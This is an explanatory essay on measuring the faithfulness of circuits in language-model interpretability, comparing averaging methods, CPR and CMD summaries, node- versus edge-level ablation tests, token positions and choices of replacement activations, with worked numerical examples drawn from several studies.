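Neither 427% nor 104% describes this circuit well. The circuit recovers 90% on two prompts and overshoots on the third, and the 427% almost entirely reflects that overshoot. In the 104%, the excess of 1.0 on the third prompt cancels the shortfalls of 0.4 and 0.3 on the others. Without this cancellation, the gaps add up to 1.7, which is 24% of the full model's total.

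Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% as a ratio of means. Miller and colleagues calculated both the ratio of means and the mean of ratios for the same circuit, with mean ablation of heads at the specified token positions, and found that the mean of ratios was substantially higher. So changing only the averaging method could noticeably change the percentage a paper reports for the IOI circuit.

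Several of their percentages for single prompts were in the tens of thousands. The spread was large even among ordinary prompts, with an interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) of up to 50 percentage points.

Some of the percentages may also have a misleading sign. The full model gives the wrong name a higher logit on 0.7% of IOI prompts, which makes the denominator negative. If the model's logit difference is −1 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit gets the answer right but scores −200%. If the circuit's is −2, it favors the wrong name more strongly than the model does and scores 200%.

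### Does the spread mean that circuits fail on single prompts?

Miller and colleagues think a good circuit's score should have a low variance across prompts as well as a good mean. In their view, the IOI circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. If the variance is high, researchers may have chosen the circuit's components partly because very high and very low scores balance out. Miller and colleagues recommend looking at the worst case as well as the average.

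Wu and colleagues disagree, at least about the extreme values. Their argument uses four quantities, which they calculate for each pair of clean and corrupt prompts:

- The behaviour, Q, is the metric on the clean prompt minus the metric on the corrupt prompt. The full model and the circuit each have their own Q.
- Faithfulness is the circuit's Q divided by the full model's Q.
- Unfaithfulness is the distance between faithfulness and 1, so 0.13 could mean either 87% or 113%.
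- Unnormalized unfaithfulness is the distance between the circuit's Q and the full model's Q, without any division.

Unfaithfulness is the unnormalized gap divided by the size of the full model's Q, so it can be large because the gap is large or because Q is small. Wu and colleagues argue that very high values come mainly from a small Q.

Their main example is subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, with prompts of the form "The [plural noun] from the [plural noun]". The metric is the total probability of plural verbs minus the total for singular verbs, and the corrupt prompt makes the first noun singular. Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit of about 826 edges for each prompt, so the scores could not differ merely because a circuit found by averaging over many prompts suited some of them better than others. Even so, unfaithfulness was low for most prompts but about 20 for sample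 78, which means that the circuit's Q was 21 times the full model's, or 19 times as large with the opposite sign.

Sample 78 was also strange in that adding edges to the circuit raised its unfaithfulness, from 0.267 with only 31 edges to around 80. Wu and colleagues explain that a small circuit can match the full model on one prompt by coincidence, even if it would behave quite differently on others. Adding edges may then make the circuit more like the model overall while making it less like the model on that prompt.

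"Pessimistic unfaithfulness" is meant to reduce this noise by taking the worst value among all tested circuits of a given size or larger. By this measure, sample 78 scores about 80 at 31 edges instead of 0.267. The measure can never rise as the circuit grows, but only because it is defined that way, and its value depends on which sizes the researchers test.

Arithmetic supports their view of sample 78. A difference between two total probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so the circuit's and full model's values can differ by at most 2. An unfaithfulness of 80 is therefore possible only if the full model's Q is at most 0.025.

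A similar argument applies to Miller and colleagues' outliers. If the full model had the average IOI logit difference of 3.56, a score of 10,000% would require the circuit to have a logit difference of 356, which is implausible. It seems much more likely that the full model was almost undecided on those prompts.

Wu and colleagues then used rank correlations to test whether this holds across prompts. They found that prompts with a smaller Q tend to have higher pessimistic unfaithfulness. This is weak evidence by itself, because dividing by a small number gives a large result even if the gap is unrelated to Q. But they also found that the unnormalized gap tends to be smaller when Q is smaller, so on these prompts the circuit's output is usually closer to the full model's in absolute terms, even though its percentage looks worse.

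They also propose that the percentage gets worse because of what they call selective contribution scaling. Each edge has a score that estimates its contribution to the output. When Q is large, a few important edges contribute much more than usual, while the many minor edges contribute only slightly more. A circuit with a fixed number of edges therefore captures a larger share of the total contribution.

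As a simplified example, suppose a circuit's edges contribute 3.6 on one prompt and all other edges contribute 0.4. The circuit recovers 90% of the total, leaving a gap of 0.4. On a weaker prompt, the contributions might be 0.3 and 0.2, so the circuit recovers only 60% even though the gap is smaller, at 0.2.

Wu and colleagues checked these trends for subject-verb agreement, IOI and Greater-Than, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, with circuits of many sizes. The trends mostly held, but many of the individual correlations weren't statistically significant. The researchers attribute the lack of significance to templates on which every prompt had low unfaithfulness, which left little variation to explain. For Greater-Than, however, the unnormalized gap first rose with Q and then fell, so they left out prompts in the top 30% of each template's range of Q. These results support the claim that prompts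 with a small Q don't usually have large gaps, but they don't show that the gap always grows with Q.

### What the small-denominator explanation leaves open

Near-zero denominators can explain scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They explain an interquartile range of up to 50 points less convincingly, because that range excludes the highest and lowest quarters of scores, though moderately small denominators could still contribute. Wu and colleagues say their account is mainly meant for extremely poor scores, so it doesn't really answer this part of Miller and colleagues' complaint. Reporting the unnormalized gap for each IOI prompt would help settle the question, but neither paper does this for the 26-head circuit.

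Small denominators also can't explain the spread that Miller and colleagues found in the docstring circuit's answer probabilities, because that metric doesn't divide by anything. The spread isn't conclusive evidence that the circuit fails, since the full model's probability may also vary from prompt to prompt, and a circuit that copied the model perfectly would then show the same spread.

Q can also be small because large effects cancel out. In the three-prompt example, the full model has a logit difference of 0.1 and the circuit has 1.1, so everything outside the circuit must lower the difference by 1.0. The small denominator exaggerates the error, but the circuit is still missing something important, and the gap between it and the full model is larger than on either of the other prompts. Wu and colleagues' correlations suggest that such cases are unusual in their data, but they could still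 occur for a particular prompt or a circuit found by another method.

Their own explanation also partly supports the point. If the important edges contribute less on weaker prompts, then a circuit of a fixed size leaves out a larger share of the model's computation on those prompts. This may not matter much to someone who wants to know how the model produces its strong preferences, but it matters more to someone studying the model's mistakes, which often occur when it has almost no preference.

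Wu and colleagues recommend reporting the ratio of means, for two reasons. Circuit-finding algorithms usually average edge scores over prompts, so the ratio of means measures the same combined behaviour that the algorithm targets. It also gives less weight to prompts with a small Q, whose high unfaithfulness they regard as mostly an artefact. They admit that the first reason isn't decisive, because one could also change the algorithm to divide each prompt's metric by its Q.

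Their recommendation avoids the extreme percentages, but it lets errors in opposite directions cancel, which was one of Miller and colleagues' main concerns. In the three-prompt example, the unfaithfulness based on the ratio of means is only 4%, although the circuit misses by 10% on two prompts and by far more on the third. Dividing the sum of the absolute gaps by the full model's total gives 24%. This version avoids extreme percentages on weak prompts and doesn't let errors cancel, so it may be a better single summary when the full model is nearly always right.

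### Combining scores from several circuit sizes

With algorithms like EAP-IG, the researcher decides how many edges to keep. A larger circuit usually scores better, so a score at one size partly reflects that decision. Mueller and colleagues avoid choosing a size by calculating the normalized score f at many sizes and drawing a curve. They summarize the curve in two ways, where k is the proportion of the model's edges in the circuit:

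CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve from k = 0 to k = 1, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1 over the same range, and 0 is best.

Suppose circuits are scored at only two sizes, weighted equally. One method's circuits score 0.5 and 1.5, and another's both score 1. Both methods have a CPR of 1, but the first has a CMD of 0.5 and the second has a CMD of 0, because the overshoot adds to the error in CMD but offsets the shortfall in CPR.

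If no circuit scores above 1, CMD equals 1 minus CPR, so the two summaries contain the same information. This no longer holds when some circuits do better than the full model. Mueller and colleagues introduced both summaries because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. CPR is meant for finding the components that help the model do the task, and CMD for finding every component with a strong effect, whether helpful or harmful.

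Mueller and colleagues test circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and join the resulting scores with straight lines. This gives large circuits most of the influence. The four sizes up to 1% of the edges together have about 1.4% of the weight, while the circuit with half of the edges has 40%. A method could therefore be much better than another at finding very small circuits, which are often the ones people want to study, and gain almost nothing on either summary.

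It also means that a useless method scores better than one might expect. If a method recovered nothing until it included every edge, the straight line between the last two points would give it a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75. Random circuits score close to this, with CMDs from 0.68 to 0.75 on the benchmark's tasks.

The next table compares several methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. The CMD values are from Mueller and colleagues. The CPR values are from Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), who tested their own new method on the same benchmark in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.

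| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (0 is best) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random circuits | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| UGS, which trains a mask over the edges | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Ablating every edge in turn | 2.30 | 0.02 |

The last four methods are almost tied on CMD, but their CPRs differ by a factor of more than two. UGS looks the worst of the four on CPR because it aims to preserve the model's behaviour. A method that matched the model perfectly at every size would have a CPR of 1, and a CPR above 1 requires circuits that behave less like the model at some sizes. The highest CPR in Edin and colleagues' comparison is 3.54, for IOI in Gemma-2 2B. Since the full model always scores 1, the smaller circuits must have averaged about 4.4.

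CPR therefore doesn't measure faithfulness in the sense of closeness to the full model. It may still be useful for finding components that promote a behaviour, but no particular value indicates a perfect circuit. Mueller and colleagues accept this, and point out that nobody knows the best or worst possible CPR and CMD for a realistic model, so they can't convert the scores to a fixed range without losing information.

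### The objection to CMD

Edin and colleagues argue that CMD can give a method a worse result for correctly identifying a harmful component. The benchmark ranks components by their signed scores for CPR, so harmful ones come last, but by absolute value for CMD, so a component with a strong negative effect enters the circuit early. Including it lowers the circuit's score and moves it further from 1. A method that failed to detect the harmful component would leave it out and might get a better CMD.

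We can check this with a model in which each component adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, which is 0 for the empty circuit and 4 for the full model. In the table, we add components one at a time and weight every circuit size equally, so the last column is a simplified CMD in percentage points.

| Effects, in the order added | Method notices the harmful component? | Score at each size | Average distance from 100% |
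| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +3, −2.5, +2, +1.5 | yes | 75%, 12.5%, 62.5%, 100% | 37.5 |
| +3, +2, +1.5, −2.5 | no | 75%, 125%, 162.5%, 100% | 28.1 |
| +5, −4, +3 | yes | 125%, 25%, 100% | 33.3 |
| +5, +3, −4 | no | 125%, 200%, 100% | 41.7 |

In the first pair of rows, the method that misses the harmful component gets the better result, as Edin and colleagues say. In the second pair, it gets the worse result because omitting the component makes the circuit overshoot by so much. Their objection shows that CMD is an unreliable test of whether a method identifies harmful components, but not that CMD always penalizes methods that identify them.

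The objection also affects how to interpret their own results. Their method, GIM, adjusts the gradients used in EAP to account for components that compensate for each other. It has an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG, but does only about as well as EAP-IG on CMD. They suggest that GIM's advantage may come from separating helpful components from harmful ones, a distinction CMD ignores when it ranks components by absolute value. This is plausible, but a higher CPR alone can't show that GIM's circuits are closer to the full model.

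## Does it matter whether whole components or single connections are tested?

Every faithfulness score depends on disabling everything outside the circuit, but researchers differ on what counts as outside. Many papers claim that particular connections matter, such as one head's output feeding another head, but test the circuit by keeping or ablating whole components. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing connections, counting three inputs for each later head. Keeping the whole head to preserve one connection also keeps the other 408, which nobody may have claimed are part of the circuit.

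### Three tests of a small circuit

Suppose a component U feeds two later components, V and W. W also receives input from another early component, T, and both V and W feed the output. The proposed circuit contains all of these connections except the one from U to W. There are three ways to test it:

- A node test keeps or ablates whole components. All four components are in the circuit, so the test ablates none of them, and U still feeds W.
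- A source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that sends at least one circuit edge. U sends a circuit edge to V, so its connection to W stays as well.
- An edge-level test keeps only the circuit's own edges. V receives U's output from the current run, but W receives U's output from the corrupt prompt.

The source-level test effectively applies a node test to a circuit described as a list of edges. The extra connection matters here only because W has its own route to the output. If W sent no circuit edges, the source-level test would ablate everything W sends, and the signal from U would stop at W.

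To see how this affects the score, suppose the circuit's edges give a logit difference of 3, and the connection from U to W adds or subtracts 1. The value that replaces it from the corrupt prompt adds nothing to the logit difference.

| Effect of U on W | Full model | Node or source-level test | Edge-level test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| helps the right answer (+1) | 4 | 4 (100%) | 3 (75%) |
| suppresses the right answer (−1) | 2 | 2 (100%) | 3 (150%) |

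The node- and source-level tests give a perfect score in both cases, even though the circuit omits an important connection. The edge-level test detects the omission, but its score can be lower or higher than theirs.

In real models, different tasks may use the same components but connect them differently. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies language models that grade text, compares circuits for several tasks in Gemma-3-12B. Circuits of the same size for different tasks overlapped substantially more in their components than in their edges. A node test can't distinguish circuits that have the same components but different edges.

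### Copying in Pythia models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares source-level and edge-level tests in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the task, the model reads five random words, a target word and ten filler words. It then reads the first five words again and has to predict the target word next. The corrupt prompt replaces the repeated words with other random words, so there is nothing to copy.

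The researchers used ACDC to find circuits for five sets of prompts, which differed in how common their words were. They then tested the edges shared by the circuits for all five sets, both at source level and at edge level. Depending on the model, this shared core's accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.99 at source level and between 0.12 and 0.62 at edge level. The gap was 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest, where the core gave the right word on about 97% of prompts at source level but only 12% at edge level.

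Larger models have more edges per component, which helps explain why the gap grew. The 70M model has 1,324 edges from 55 sources (its 54 components and the initial token representations), or about 24 each. The 1.4B model has 80,581 edges from 409 sources, or about 197 each. In a source-level test, one circuit edge can therefore bring in many more unselected edges in the larger model.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the 410M model has the same number of components and edges as the 1.4B model. Its shared core already had an accuracy of about 0.51 at edge level, so the gap there was less than 0.5. A source-level test can also put back more when the core leaves out more, and the 410M core left out less. It recovered 53% of the full circuits' accuracy on its own, compared with 14% for the 1.4B core.

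These results concern the shared core, not whole circuits. In the models with at least 160M parameters, every whole circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy at edge level, so a source-level test could have inflated those scores much less. The experiment shows that a source-level test can give an excellent score to a very incomplete circuit, but not that published scores are typically 85 points too high. The researchers ran this comparison only on the copying task, not on the grammatical task they used to check some of their other findings.

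An edge-level test also requires the edges to form unbroken paths. With the same number of edges, ACDC circuits reached accuracies of 0.92 in the 160M model and 0.88 in the 1.4B model, while EAP-IG circuits reached only 0.15 and 0.02. The researchers note that EAP-IG ranks edges independently, so the highest-ranked ones may not join up. A source-level test would repair many of these breaks, because it restores all the connections between components that send at least one circuit edge.

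### Why an edge-level test can give a higher score

Miller and colleagues got the opposite result for the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as connections between heads at particular token positions, but had tested whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the percentage of the logit difference recovered was substantially higher. With connections at the specified positions, the median was well above 100%. They found this worrying because this test matched Wang and colleagues' claim more closely than any other they ran.

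They don't say what caused it. The second row of the table suggests that the test may have cut connections that normally suppress the right answer. For example, the IOI circuit includes two heads that work against the right answer. A node test leaves their inputs from the circuit's other heads intact, while an edge test cuts any inputs that the circuit doesn't list, which could weaken the suppression. A few prompts with tiny denominators are a less likely explanation, since they hardly affect a median.

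The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues provides indirect evidence for this. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition in which teams submitted circuits to the benchmark. The best entry for IOI in GPT-2 small had a CPR of 2.43, which is possible only if some of its circuits had a much larger logit difference than the full model. Cutting edges can therefore raise the logit difference well above its normal level in the same model and on the same task.

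However, methods with a high CPR are designed to favour edges that help the right answer, and Wang and colleagues didn't choose their circuit that way. The benchmark shows that the explanation is possible but not that it's correct for the 26 heads. A more direct test would be to restore the missing edges to the IOI circuit one at a time and see which ones lower the logit difference.

If the explanation is right, the two studies agree more than they seem to. In both, cutting the unlisted edges made the circuit behave less like the full model, lowering accuracy in the copying task and pushing the logit difference too high in IOI.

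A metric based on distance would count both changes as errors. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an AI agent to remove edges from GPT-2 small, uses such a score:

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

Here KL is the divergence between the circuit and the full model, and KL_cut is the divergence with every edge cut. The score can't exceed 1, no matter how strongly the circuit favours the right answer.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends reporting edge-level scores as the main result and treating source-level scores as an upper bound. That is reasonable for the copying results, but source-level scores aren't always an upper bound. In the second row of the table, the source-level score is 100% and the edge-level score is 150%.

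Miller and colleagues also tested the docstring circuit, scoring it by accuracy. The original researchers had described particular edges but tested whole heads, using activations from corrupt prompts as replacements. Miller and colleagues conclude that testing edges with the same kind of replacement might have given the original researchers much less confidence in their circuit, while testing edges with mean activations might have given them more. So even with one circuit and one metric, moving from components to edges can raise or lower the score, depending on the replacement values.

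### Token positions

A head or an edge may matter at only some token positions. In IOI, for instance, a head that detects repeated names is useful at the second mention of a name but also runs at every other position.

For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues consistently got lower scores when they ignored the specified positions, even though doing so leaves more of the model working. This fits the idea that some of the extra activity suppresses the right answer.

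In the docstring circuit, limiting the heads or edges to their specified positions led to low scores. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuit performs important computation at positions the original description left out. The original test couldn't have revealed this, because it kept the circuit's heads working at every position.

Most automatic methods give each edge a single score for all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two problems with this:

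- Scores can cancel out. An edge with a score of 100 at one position and −100 at another has a total of 0, so it looks unimportant.
- Many small scores can outweigh one large score. An edge that scores 1 at each of ten positions has a higher total than an edge that scores 8 at one position and 0 elsewhere.

They measured both effects for IOI in GPT-2 small by ranking the edges in different ways and comparing the top 1%. Allowing scores to cancel changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, while using a different sample of prompts with the same ranking method changed 3.9%. Ranking edges by their largest score at any position, instead of the sum of their absolute scores, changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between samples.

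PEAP extends EAP by treating a component at each position as a separate node and adding edges for the information that attention heads move between positions. On the Greater-Than task, PEAP's circuits were about as faithful as those from ordinary EAP but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Position-aware circuits also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes on IOI and on a test of gender bias.

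Some of this saving comes from how edges are counted. A circuit that ignores positions has to keep each edge at every position, so an edge useful at only one position of a 12-token prompt adds 11 unnecessary copies. Leaving out those copies is an advantage if the aim is to explain what happens at each position. But we can't directly compare the number of edges in a position-aware circuit with the number in an ordinary ACDC circuit, where one edge covers all positions.

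Position-aware circuits also need prompts whose positions match. "The war lasted from" and "The Black Plague lasted from" have different lengths, so the fourth token has a different role in each. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide prompts into labelled spans. "War" and "Black Plague" are each a single "subject" span. They call this division a schema and use a language model to create it.

The choice of spans can affect the score. For Greater-Than, the human-written schema split the start year into its first two digits and its last two. A schema that the language model produced without any information about GPT-2's computation put all four digits in one span. Circuits based on that schema were less faithful than those based on the human schema at small sizes but more faithful at larger ones. When the researchers gave the language model the tokens that most influenced GPT-2's output, its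 schema split the year the same way as the human one, and faithfulness was about the same.

Even an edge-level test may keep more than the task needs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* keeps or ablates each edge at all positions together, so the edge-level test on which its shared core scores low could have been stricter. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* intervenes more specifically, restoring activations only at the token positions that each edge involves.

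### Neurons and the size of a circuit

Researchers can also divide components into smaller units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* does this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. An MLP block computes one activation per neuron, then combines the activations into the output it adds to the residual stream. A circuit can be made of individual neuron activations or of individual numbers in that output.

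Circuits made of neuron activations needed about one-hundredth as many units as circuits made of individual numbers in the MLP's output to reach similar faithfulness. The researchers suggest this is because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each activation separately, which gives individual activations a special role that individual output numbers don't have. With their best method for choosing neurons, about 200 were enough for almost perfect faithfulness.

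That test selected whole neurons (nodes). The researchers then started with the 1,000 most important neurons and selected individual connections (edges) between them. Faithfulness was over 80% with about 100,000 edges. The 200-neuron circuit scored higher, even though 200 neurons can have at most 19,900 direct connections among themselves.

This second experiment may not have been an edge-level test. The paper says that it removes any neuron that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, then evaluates the circuit as before. But its evaluation formula replaces neuron activations, not the signals on edges. If the researchers applied the formula literally, one neuron in the circuit could still affect another through an edge that the method had removed. The 80% would then be closer to a source-level score.

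Comparing the sizes of such different circuits requires a common unit. Mueller and colleagues propose a weighted edge count:

size = Σ (number of u's neurons in the circuit / number of neurons in u)

The sum is over all edges in the circuit, and u is the component that sends each edge. Keeping a whole component counts as keeping all of its outgoing edges, and keeping an eighth of its neurons counts as keeping an eighth of each of those edges. The table shows the results for GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges and layers numbered from 0 to 11.

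| What the circuit keeps | Weighted edges | Share of the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A head in layer 0 | 409 | 1.26% |
| An eighth of the neurons in that head | 51 | 0.16% |
| A head in layer 6 | 187 | 0.58% |
| A head in layer 11 | 2 | 0.006% |

Including a whole early head takes many edges because the head feeds many later components. The benchmark's smallest circuits are limited to 0.1% of the edges, or 32 in this model, which is too few to include even one whole head from any layer before the last. Even 10% of the edges would cover only about 17 whole heads from layer 6.

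Mueller and colleagues think this is why methods that choose whole components do badly on their benchmark. For IOI in GPT-2 small, two such methods had CMDs of 0.27 and 0.38, compared with 0.03 for the corresponding edge methods. The component methods may have found the right heads but been penalized for including connections they didn't need. Their poor scores are therefore weak evidence that they misjudge which components matter.

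Component methods sometimes score higher than edge methods, though. For multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, Arad and colleagues list a CPR of 1.87 for a component method and 1.22 for the best edge method. The same component method did much worse on CMD, at 0.33 compared with 0.09 for the best edge method. Its circuits promoted the right answer strongly but didn't match the full model well.

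The weighted edge count can't convert every kind of circuit either. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any single number in a component's output, whereas the 200 neurons in Llama are activations inside the MLP blocks. The Llama study also counts the same neuron at two token positions as two units. Expressing those 200 neurons as a percentage of the model's edges would require further rules.

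### Should a circuit claimed as edges be tested as edges?

Miller and colleagues think it does. They say that researchers often have no clearly correct way to test a circuit, but that a circuit defined by edges should be tested by ablating edges, and one defined at specific token positions should be tested at those positions.

A node test can't show that the listed edges are enough. In the example with U, V and W, it gives the same score whether or not the circuit includes the edge from U to W. Node and edge tests can give very different scores in practice, as they do for the shared core in the 1.4B Pythia model. Running both on the same circuit is useful because a gap between the scores means the unlisted edges matter, whether they help the right answer or suppress it.

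If researchers claim only that a set of heads is enough for a task, a node test is appropriate. An edge-level test would require extra claims about how the heads are connected. Conmy and colleagues added such claims when they compared ACDC with two algorithms that score components, because they turned those algorithms' results into edge circuits by including every edge between two important components. Miller and colleagues point out that this conversion may make it impossible for the algorithms to rank the edges correctly, since two components can both be important even if the connection between them isn't.

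One possible objection to edge-level tests is that they can put the model into an unnatural state. In the example, V receives U's output from the clean prompt while W receives U's output from the corrupt prompt. A later component that reads from both V and W may get a combination of signals that no real prompt would produce. A low score could be partly due to this conflict, not just to missing connections. Node tests can also mix clean and corrupt information, but every later component receives the same version of U's output.

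The rule is also hard to follow completely. Some papers make claims about paths, which are chains of edges. An edge-level test keeps every edge in the claimed paths, but it also keeps any other path those edges form. Suppose A and B both feed C, which feeds D and E. If the circuit needs only the paths A–C–D and B–C–E, an edge-level test still lets A influence E and B influence D. Ruling this out requires testing the circuit path by path, which is often impractical.

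## How much depends on the prompts that supply the replacement activations?

An edge-level test can mix clean and corrupt signals in combinations that no real prompt would produce. How much this matters depends on what the corrupt signals contain. Unless researchers use zeros or random noise, they take the replacement activations from a second set of prompts, and their choice of prompts determines which information the test removes.

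Mean and resample ablation keep whatever is constant across the prompts that supply the replacement activations. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that zero ablation removes this too. For IOI, Miller and colleagues therefore suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if the circuit only has to pick the right name.

### A small model with two correct circuits

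Miller and colleagues illustrate this with X-Proportion, a tiny transformer. The tool Tracr compiled its weights from a short program instead of training them, so researchers know exactly how it works. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w", the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

Only four parts of the model matter: the input, an MLP block in the first layer, an attention head in the second layer, and the output. The head has to average over the tokens up to the current one, so it needs each token's position. It gets this directly from the input, along an edge that carries nothing else the model uses.

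Under zero ablation, this edge belongs to the circuit, because zeros erase the positional information and the head can no longer average correctly. Under resample ablation it doesn't belong, because the third token of a corrupt prompt has the same position as the third token of the clean prompt, so the replacement changes nothing the head uses. Under mean ablation, the result depends on how the average is taken. A separate average for each position would preserve the positional information, but a single average over all positions would blur it.

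Conmy and colleagues had used this model to compare ACDC with two other discovery methods. Subnetwork Probing trains a mask that removes as much of the model as possible while keeping the output similar, and Head Importance Scoring estimates importance from gradients. None of the three methods fully recovered the reference circuit. That circuit contained the edges needed under zero ablation, but all three methods used or approximated resample ablation.

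Miller and colleagues adapted the other two methods to score edges, as ACDC does, and tested all three against both possible reference circuits. Recovery was still imperfect with the zero-ablation reference but perfect with the resample-ablation reference, where each method ranked every edge in the circuit above every edge outside it. They got the same result with a second compiled model, which reverses a sequence.

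Compiled models usually have few interactions, which are cases where a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) checked 129 compiled programs and found practically no interactions in 99 of them. Trained models have many interactions, and these make the choice of replacement values matter in ways that are harder to explain as a difference in task.

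### Removing a signal or reversing it

Miller and colleagues report the largest change for the circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls which sport an athlete plays. Each corrupt prompt names an athlete from a different sport. When they mean-ablated the whole model, its accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing among three sports. Resample ablation reduced it to 0%, because the replacement activations always pointed to a wrong sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation, but far higher under mean ablation.

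The same circuit can do well on one test and fail the other. As a simplified example, suppose the right sport leads a wrong one by 3 logits in the full model, with 1 coming from the circuit and 2 from everything else. Mean ablation reduces the outside contribution to 0, so the right sport still leads by 1. Resample ablation turns it into a contribution of 2 for the wrong sport, which then leads by 1.

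| Replacement | Circuit's lead | Circuit's answer | Empty circuit's lead | Normalized score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1 | right | 0 | 33% |
| Corrupt prompt with the other answer | −1 | wrong | −3 | 33% |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, but the normalized score stays the same because the empty circuit's lead also falls. If contributions simply added up like this, the normalized logit difference would not depend on which of the two replacements researchers used.

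In IOI, the effects of the replacement activations clearly aren't additive. The names in the ABC prompts are unrelated to those in the clean prompt, so they shouldn't favour either answer. If the effects were additive, resample and mean ablation would therefore give the same average logit difference, even without normalization. But Miller and colleagues got systematically lower scores with resample ablation. The difference was highly significant when they ablated heads (p = 0.00001), though not when they ablated edges. Zhang and colleagues' margin score for the same 26 heads was also lower with resampling.

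Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between the circuit and the heads outside it, using 1,000 IOI prompts and replacement activations from ABC prompts. Ablating every head outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, compared with 0.46 in Wang and colleagues' original test, which used mean activations and specific token positions. Once the circuit itself had been ablated, ablating the outside heads raised the logit difference by 1.08. The outside heads therefore help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. If the two groups of heads contributed additively, ablating the outside heads would change the logit difference by the same amount in both cases.

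### How much of the damage comes from false information?

Li and Janson (*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, 2024) distinguish two kinds of damage from ablating a component. Deletion is the loss of information the component supplied. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or send later components contradictory signals. They argue that an ablation should measure only deletion, as far as possible.

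Their method replaces a component's output with a constant, trained to keep the ablated model as close as possible to the full model. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so the replacement deletes everything the component's output conveyed about it. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average, because a random replacement does the average damage of many constants, which can't be lower than the damage of the best one. Any damage beyond that of the best constant must therefore come from spoofing.

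The table shows their results for single attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, with damage measured by KL divergence on IOI.

| Replacement | Damage to the median component, relative to the best constant | Rank correlation with matched ABC prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros | 9.0 times | 0.590 |
| Another IOI prompt, chosen at random | 5.6 times | 0.828 |
| Mean over ABC prompts | 3.2 times | 0.833 |
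| Mean over IOI prompts | 3.0 times | 0.825 |
| Matched ABC prompt | 1.1 times | 1 |
| Best constant | 1 | 0.907 |

By this measure, most of the damage from replacing activations with zeros or means is spoofing. Matched ABC prompts do much better, probably because they share every word with the clean prompt except the names. Because of this overlap, they can also leak some information about the clean prompt, so the rule about the best constant doesn't apply to them.

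The choice of replacement also has a large effect on whole circuits. Li and Janson searched for the best IOI circuits under each type of ablation. At 1,000 edges, replacing activations with the best constants gave a KL divergence 32% lower than using matched ABC prompts, 62% lower than using means and 88% lower than using random IOI prompts.

The choice of replacement activations also changes how good the hand-found IOI circuit looks. With the best constants, the search found a circuit of the same size whose KL divergence was 29% lower, which suggests the hand-found circuit is fairly close to the best available. With the other replacements, the search found smaller circuits whose divergence was 84% to 85% lower, which suggests it is far from the best. Li and Janson think the first result is more credible, since researchers chose the hand-found circuit by studying the mechanism in detail.

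Optimal ablation still requires experimenters to choose how to train the constants. Li and Janson train them to match the full model's output, whereas Mueller and colleagues train them on cross-entropy, the standard language-modelling loss, over the task's prompts. Mueller and colleagues also compute each component's constant separately and in advance, although the best value depends on which other components the experimenter ablates. Because training uses IOI prompts, the constants may preserve anything those prompts share, including the repetition of one name. Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC prompts to avoid preserving that repetition.

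### Why zero isn't neutral

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to see what zeros do. They study models that judge whether a statement is true or false, and they pair each statement with one that has the opposite answer. If a neuron's activation is a on the statement and a′ on its partner, they place any replacement value v on a scale:

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

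where m is the midpoint between a and a′. The unchanged activation is at 1, the partner's activation is at −1, and 0 means the neuron favours neither answer.

Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m is 4. For the true statement, zero ablation gives λ = 2(4 − 0) / (2 − 6) = −2. Zeroing the neuron therefore makes it signal "false" twice as strongly as it does on the false statement, instead of removing the signal.

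Mean ablation is close to neutral on average if the prompts include equal numbers of true and false statements. But on pairs where the neuron's two activations are close together, even a small distance from their midpoint produces a large λ, and Ahmad and colleagues found values as far from neutral as 5.1. With resampling from a balanced set, half of the replacements change almost nothing and the other half reverse the signal. These results are for individual neurons and similar small units, so they don't show how much a circuit's score would change.

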